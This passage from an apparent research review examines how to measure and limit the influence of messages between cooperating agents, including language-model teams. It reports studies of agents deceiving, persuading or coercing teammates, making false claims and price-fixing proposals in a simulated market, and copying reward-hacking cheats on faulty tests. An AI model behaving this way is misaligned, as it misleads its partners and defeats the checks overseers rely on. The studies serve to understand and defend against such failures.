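With more than two agents, Li and Dennis average the power of the different partners, which can hide a single dangerous one. If one of ten partners could destroy 100 points and the others nothing, the average is only 10. Using the maximum instead would reveal that partner but would still miss a coalition such as the two testers. Piazza and colleagues acknowledge the problem of coalitions and say training against them could take a lot of computation.

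Work on larger teams has begun to address group failures. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the agents whose failure would hurt a team most. Its measure of vulnerability has separate terms for the agent, the rest of the population, and the interaction between them. An average of separate powers lacks the interaction term. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined this approach with a penalty on communicative power, or to have independently repeated the experiments of Piazza and colleagues.

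### Dropping messages in training

Deleting some messages at random during training also reduces agents' dependence on messages, and takes much less computation. This works well when the problem is a bad connection. In the simulated chase from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors*, the score of a team trained with perfect communication fell from 75.9 to 1.5 under the heaviest message loss. A team trained with 20% of its messages missing still scored 68.7.

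Training with missing messages doesn't prepare a receiver for false ones. If the deploying agent trains with an honest tester whose messages sometimes go missing, it learns to hold a change when it hears nothing and to follow the tester otherwise. A tester that inverts its reports can then mislead it completely. Piazza and colleagues similarly note that random deletion can reduce dependence on messages in general, while their method targets adversarial ones.

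### Training against an attacker

Power regularisation is close to adversarial training, in which agents practise against an opponent that tries to harm them. Li and Dennis's sample-based version is adversarial training with an opponent that acts rarely and for one step at a time. These limits matter because an unlimited opponent can make cooperation impossible to learn.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) examines this failure. In a cooperative game, an adversary that wants its partner to do badly can refuse to do its part, so the partner fails whatever it does and learns nothing. In a game about collecting matching coins, an agent trained with such an adversary ended with a reward of 0.

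The remedy is to allow only adversaries whose behaviour would be the best response to some possible partner. Such an adversary can be awkward to work with but not purely destructive. Agents trained against such adversaries in the coin game earned 0.72 and 0.88 under two kinds of attack. The restriction also helped find hidden weaknesses. In an Overcooked kitchen, an agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an adversary that walked anticlockwise, because the agent expected its partner to walk clockwise.

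This remedy suits partners with unfamiliar habits better than saboteurs, whose behaviour may not be a sensible response to anyone. A power penalty accounts for the worst action a partner could take but gives it limited weight, so the agent still has a reason to learn the task.

Adversarial training can also fail because there are too many possible messages. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022), Sun, Zheng and colleagues trained agents against a learned attacker that could rewrite two of the messages they received. Those agents were no more robust than agents with no defence, and under strong attacks both sometimes did worse than an agent that never communicated. Training against the misleading sender gave the best result in the door game, but that sender could report only two things. Because communicative power regularisation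 also trains on adversarial messages, its success in the door game may not carry over to richer messages. Attacks are also improving. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) reports that they were more effective when the attacker chose carefully which messages to alter and when, particularly against more robust communication methods.

### Voting over subsets of messages

Sun and colleagues offer a defence that doesn't depend on predicting the attack. It requires a receiver with several senders, fewer than half of which are corrupted, and works as follows:

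1. During training, give the receiver a small random subset of its messages at each step, so that it learns to act on any such subset.
2. After deployment, form every possible subset of that size and work out what the receiver would do with each.
3. Take the action with the most votes. If actions are numbers, such as speeds, take the median.

With nine agents, each receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. If two messages are corrupted, 15 pairs contain only honest messages and 13 contain at least one corrupted message. An action with more than 13 votes must therefore include a vote from at least one honest pair. For speeds, the median must lie within the range given by the honest pairs, because they are the majority. If that range is 40 to 50 miles per hour, the receiver can't end up at 90.

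The guarantee holds at every step as long as the condition on votes holds, so a persistent attacker can't weaken it over time. The receiver can still take an action that only one honest pair recommended, and that action may be a poor one. In tests with teams of nine and ten agents, one or two learned attackers hardly reduced the receiver's reward.

The protection depends on several honest senders having overlapping information. Larger subsets give the receiver more information but are more likely to include a corrupted message. With triples instead of pairs, only 20 of 56 subsets in the example above would be clean, so the guarantee for the median would fail. The method adds no computation to training, but the receiver has to calculate 28 actions at each step instead of one. Other defences try to detect malicious messages and repair or discard them. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026)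 notes that existing defences typically add stages to communication, which makes training and deployment require more resources.

A penalty on a partner's power has its clearest advantage where voting is impossible. With a single tester, the deploying agent can only decide how far to rely on that tester, and the penalty makes this decision depend on how much a false report could destroy. If it had eight testers with access to the same evidence, it could use voting to keep most of the benefit of their reports without having to distrust them all.

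## Teams of language-model agents

The sender in the door game could make only two reports, but language models can choose among far more messages. A 64-token message from a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens can contain up to 1,101 bits by the formula in *StateBridge* (2026), enough for roughly 10³³¹ different messages. In some teams, the sender passes on vectors instead of text, which are lists of numbers that the model computes internally. These latent messages can hold even more information, and people can't read them.

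Computing CIC, the influence score based on setting messages by hand, requires the receiver's response to every message the sender might write. Language-model agents can write too many different messages to test them all, so an experimenter has to choose a few alternatives, and what the score measures depends on that choice.

### What to replace the message with

| Alternative | What the comparison measures |
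|---|---|
| No message | The effect of receiving this message, including any effect that any message would have |
| A message about another task | The effect of content about this task |
| A paraphrase | The effect of the wording |
| The receiver's own draft | What a separate sender adds beyond extra computation |

Suppose a testing agent tells a deploying agent, "All 40 tests pass". Replacing that message with a paraphrase such as "Every one of the 40 tests succeeded" should not change the deploying agent's decision. If it does, the agent is responding to the wording, perhaps because the two agents share a hidden code. But a paraphrase that accidentally drops a qualification can also change the decision, so the experimenter has to check that the paraphrase preserves the meaning.

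*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* made the other three comparisons with two sizes of the Qwen3 language model. The sender passed on a cache of its internal state, and the researchers replaced this cache just before the receiver read it, keeping everything else the same. The tasks were school maths problems (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH-500) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). The effect of the real message on accuracy splits exactly into two parts, in percentage points:

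| Task and model size | Real message against none | Message about another problem against none | Real message against one about another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

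On GSM8K, the smaller model's accuracy barely changed because two effects nearly cancelled out. Receiving a message of this kind lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and having content about the right problem restored about 5. Accuracy was 2 points higher with a message the receiver generated itself than with the sender's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With the larger model on MATH-500, about four fifths of the gain remained when the message was about a different problem. The samples contained only 40 to 100 problems, so several of these effects could be zero.

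The audit also measured how much each message changed the probabilities of the receiver's first token. Large changes in these probabilities did not reliably accompany large changes in accuracy. A score based on the first token could therefore rank messages quite differently from one based on the receiver's final answer.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger dependence on message content in a channel trained specifically for latent messages. The agents were diffusion language models, which write an answer by revising the whole text over several passes. Two agents each held one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver was right 72.6% of the time with no message, 80.8% with its partner's messages and 46.8% with messages about a different question.

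The partner's messages improved performance by 8.2 points compared with silence and by 34.0 points compared with wrong messages. The larger figure includes both the benefit of right messages and the harm done by wrong ones. The most relevant comparison for an auditor concerned about a misaligned sender may be between wrong messages and silence, where wrong messages lowered performance by 25.8 points.

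Gazzaev and colleagues also swapped individual facts in a simpler lookup task. The receiver chose the answer that matched the substituted fact in 72.9% of cases, the same as its accuracy with the original facts. It couldn't see the sender's evidence, so it couldn't tell that a fact had changed.

### How much information can a sample prove?

Researchers often estimate mutual information with a lower bound, a figure that the true value should exceed. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that sample size severely limits any such guarantee. Suppose a method's estimate stays below the true value at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. With N samples, where N is at least 50, the estimate will then be no higher than this at least 96% of the time:

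2 ln N + 5 nats

With 10,000 samples, an analyst can certify at most 23 nats (34 bits) of mutual information, and with a million, at most 47 bits. Certifying the full 1,101 bits of a 64-token message would take about 10¹⁶⁵ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) describes the same problem as a sample requirement that grows exponentially with the mutual information.

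The proof relies on the fact that a sample without repeats reveals little about how many possibilities exist. Suppose an analyst collects 1,000 messages and all are different. The sender might be choosing from an astronomical number of messages or from only a million, because 1,000 random draws from a million would contain no repeat about 60% of the time. A method guaranteed never to overestimate has to allow for the smaller number. In general, N different messages are consistent with a total of roughly N² possibilities, whose entropy is 2 ln N.

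The theorem makes it hard to measure how much information a message contains, but it is much less of a problem for measuring the message's influence on a simple decision. If the deploying agent can only ship or hold, the mutual information between message and action is at most 1 bit, far below the ceiling. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* similarly tests whether a latent message reveals that the sender's answer was correct, rather than measuring everything in the message. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) attempts a broader measurement, estimating from text how much an agent can influence its environment.

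McAllester and Stratos suggest another estimator for large amounts of information. An analyst trains one model to predict a message without other input and another to predict it from what the sender knew, then subtracts the second model's average error, in nats, from the first's. Each error can only overestimate the entropy it stands for, so their difference can be too high or too low. The method therefore gives no guarantee, but it can produce large estimates from samples of a practical size.

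Neither approach proves that influence is small. To enforce a limit, a designer needs an upper bound. A low figure from a lower-bound estimator may only mean that the sample was small or the estimator was weak.

### When honest agents communicate badly

Low influence can also have innocent causes. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) separates three ways honest communication can fail. The format may lose necessary information, the sender may choose the wrong facts, or the receiver may misuse what it gets.

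One of their examples has an agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If the agents tell each other the connector types, they can determine whether the order is correct. If each reports only its own probability of a match, both honestly say 50%, whatever they have seen. Chu and Shen calculate the loss from exchanging only probabilities as:

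Δ = I(Y; U | S, P)

Y is the correct answer, U is all the private evidence, S is the information the agents share, and P is the set of exact probabilities they report. The formula measures how much information about the answer the evidence still contains once the reports are known, which is one bit for the connectors.

In a larger version with 60 cases, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers. When the agents forwarded the specifications instead, a language model answered all 60 correctly. The two Qwen models had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so their error came from the message format.

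To test how senders choose facts, Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of repair decisions and another an error code to look up. With a limit of 64 tokens per delivery, the pair answered 74 of 100 questions when the first agent sent as much of the table as it could, and all 100 when it received the error code first. A compact encoding removed this advantage by fitting a complete table of 64 entries into the same limit. A token limit therefore only loosely limits information, because an agent can send more by encoding it better.

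Receivers also made mistakes when they had complete information. When a compact message contained all 1,024 entries of a larger table, the receiver answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 correctly when given eight times as much room for reasoning.

All the senders in these experiments were trying to help. An auditor who compared the receiver's results with what the team collectively knew would still find a loss in each case, and could wrongly suspect the sender. A fair baseline therefore needs an honest sender with the same message format, length limit and receiver.

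### Teammates that persuade or deceive

Experimenters can also change the sender's instructions and let it write its own messages. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, told one language model to influence another and compared the results with runs without that instruction. The sender was told to use persuasion (arguments without false claims), deception (creating false beliefs) or coercion (threats). In three settings, the receiver was supposed to reject a flawed request, such as code with a known security weakness. The instruction raised approval rates by 19 percentage points for persuasion, 31 for deception and 6 for coercion. Part of the increase may come from persistence, because the sender could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision.

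Smith and colleagues also tested agents of equal standing. Two research agents shared a forum, and one tried to persuade the other to pursue an unproductive direction. Persuasion made the second agent 21 percentage points more likely to change direction. When agents negotiated meeting times, deception raised the sender's average outcome by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Persuasion and coercion raised it little, because more negotiations ended without agreement.

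### Noticing a bad teammate is not enough

Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, studied what a team does after one member starts to cause trouble. They ran 720 episodes of a kitchen game based on Overcooked, in which four language-model agents had 180 seconds to make soup while talking in a shared chat. In most episodes, hidden instructions made one agent misbehave about 30% of the time:

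- The Reneger promised to do one thing and did another.
- The Misallocator took over its teammates' jobs.
- The Disruptor put ingredients in inconvenient places, which slowed down everyone after it.

Heo and colleagues divided a team's response to a problem into detection, correction and calibration. Detection occurred when a teammate first mentioned the problem, and correction when the others adapted to it. The team couldn't change the behavior of the agent at fault because chat had no effect on its actions. Calibration concerned how closely the agents should watch each other. Under weak monitoring, they were told to point out bottlenecks, and under strong monitoring, also to identify who was responsible.

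| Troublemaker | Episodes where a teammate named it | Episodes where one message named it and described the problem | Soups, weak monitoring | Soups, strong monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Does not apply | Does not apply | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Reneger | 90% | 61% | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 88% | 54% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Disruptor | 97% | 31% | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Teams named the Disruptor as the culprit most often but recovered least. They kept asking it to bring the missing ingredient without realising that it had put the ingredient somewhere else. Teams with a Reneger recovered best, often because a teammate quietly did the promised job. Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on naming the culprit and describing the problem in the same message. The evidence is a correlation across three kinds of misbehaviour, and a problem that is easy to describe may also be easy to work around.

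Strong monitoring reduced output by 3.0 soups, or 37.5%, when everyone was cooperating, because agents interrupted each other over ordinary delays. It increased output by 2.1 soups when there was a Disruptor. Based on these figures, if Disruptors were the only threat, strong monitoring would be worthwhile only if more than about 59% of teams had one. The experiment used a single game that allowed very little time, so the trade-off could differ in slower work.

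### False claims between competing businesses

Language models in a simulated market sent misleading messages when their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited deception. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,583 emails from 20 simulations in which the models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year. The researchers classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. About 65% of these were false factual claims.

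If an agent had received a misaligned email from the same partner among the previous five, the odds that its next email would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high (95% interval 1.25 to 2.18). Applied to the average 12.6% chance of an email being misaligned, that would correspond to about 19%. The odds ratio was 1.42 when Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself. They don't claim that one email caused the next, since both could result from the same difficult negotiation. An agent's own earlier misaligned emails predicted its later ones about equally well.

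Li and colleagues also looked for intent in summaries of the agents' reasoning. They found it in 33 of the 218 misaligned emails with available reasoning, mostly proposals to collude, and in none of the 131 false factual claims. Many false claims may have been mistakes. For example, agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in their bank records. In 73% of these cases, the agent had looked at those records within the past simulated day.

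However, summaries can omit a model's actual reasons. The researchers found 69 other emails that looked acceptable, although the reasoning summaries showed the sender knowingly misrepresenting something. A signed score, which falls when a message makes the receiver's beliefs less accurate, would count a careless falsehood and a deliberate one equally. This may be right for limiting harm, but the score can't show whether the sender needs better record-keeping or different goals.

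### Cheating spreads through a shared record

Agents can also influence each other by leaving their work where others can see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with 20,111 agents in total. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to explain if they couldn't complete the task.

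When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Because live teammates wrote that record, the agents who saw cheats may also have been working on problems that made cheating more likely. Vaid therefore planted the same cheat in different records and changed one feature at a time. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the record still showed how to cheat. Rejection reduced copying, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

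Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

One experiment gives an unusually direct test of whether a penalty on influence would target the right messages. All agents saw a cheat with no label, and some also saw a chat message:

| Chat message | Agents that cheated |
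|---|---|
| None | 54 of 84 |
| The cheater recommends the cheat | 53 of 84 |
| An honest agent warns against it | 18 of 84 |

If each message appears with probability one half and all the agents are pooled, the warning has about 0.14 bits of influence on whether an agent cheats, and the cheater's recommendation has about 0.0001 bits. An influence penalty on the chat would therefore discourage agents from responding to the honest warning and have almost no effect on the cheating, which spread through the code in the shared record.

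Warnings worked best before the system accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when it showed the cheat as accepted.

### Effects beyond the next action

Measuring only an agent's next action would show whether it copied a cheat, but not what it did later. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the lasting influence apparently came from the conversation itself, so clearing an agent's context between tasks may reduce it.

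Influence also spread to agents that never saw the original message. Vaid placed one permanent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. A one-step score for the original cheater would count only its six neighbours. However, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem, so the cheating didn't always last.

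*CONSCIENTIA* (2026) examined 1,500 episodes from a simulation of New York in which some agents tried to lead others off their routes. Longer conversations were associated with more manipulation. Agents often corrected a single mistake but still drifted off course under sustained manipulation, which was their main weakness. The analysis used existing records, so the longer conversations may have had causes other than manipulation.

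An auditor can measure a message's delayed effects by saving the state of the whole team, replacing that message and letting every agent continue from there. By contrast, the message replays in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* keep the recorded history fixed, so they measure one decision at a time. In another experiment, the researchers removed an internal component related to message content and let two models play complete games. The models then changed their actions more often, and this effect included their responses to each other's altered moves.

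These longer tests need a simple outcome, such as whether any agent cheats in the next ten tasks, because the mutual information between a message and the entire later transcript could be larger than a realistic sample can certify. The team's random choices will also vary between runs, so an auditor has to repeat each version many times.

### Has anyone trained such teams to limit influence?

No published experiment appears to have trained language-model agents with a penalty on how much messages influence the receiver. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found few methods that assign credit to individual messages and none that limit the information agents exchange in the way earlier work on learned signals did.

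Researchers have trained language models to communicate with fewer words, but to save resources rather than to limit the influence of misleading messages. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) penalises the cost of messages. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), agents learn to bid for the chance to speak, based on how valuable they expect their messages to be. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes a training method called OPTIMA that reduced the tokens agents used on maths problems by up to 88.5%. None of this work appears to have tested the shorter messages against a misaligned sender. Such a sender may gain influence by winning an auction for the chance to speak, because it has less competition.

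Other projects reward agents for influencing others. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trains agents partly on whether their messages move other players in the intended direction, including misdirecting suspicion when they play a werewolf. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trains senders against a single receiver and finds they also become more persuasive with other models, so the skill doesn't depend only on that receiver's weaknesses.

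*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding senders only for successful persuasion teaches them misaligned shortcuts. Showing one model examples of honest persuasion before this training reduced its use of these shortcuts by 45%, but the improvement faded as the training continued.

The closest method to a selective limit on influence applies to single models. *Resist and Update* (2026) compares a model's internal state under pressure with its state without the incentive to misreport. It then moves the parts that determine the model's answer and confidence towards the state without pressure. The model resists the pressure but still responds to evidence that the designers allow it to use. In a team, this might protect a receiver from threats or flattery, but a false factual claim would be harder to block because it would reach the receiver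 as evidence.
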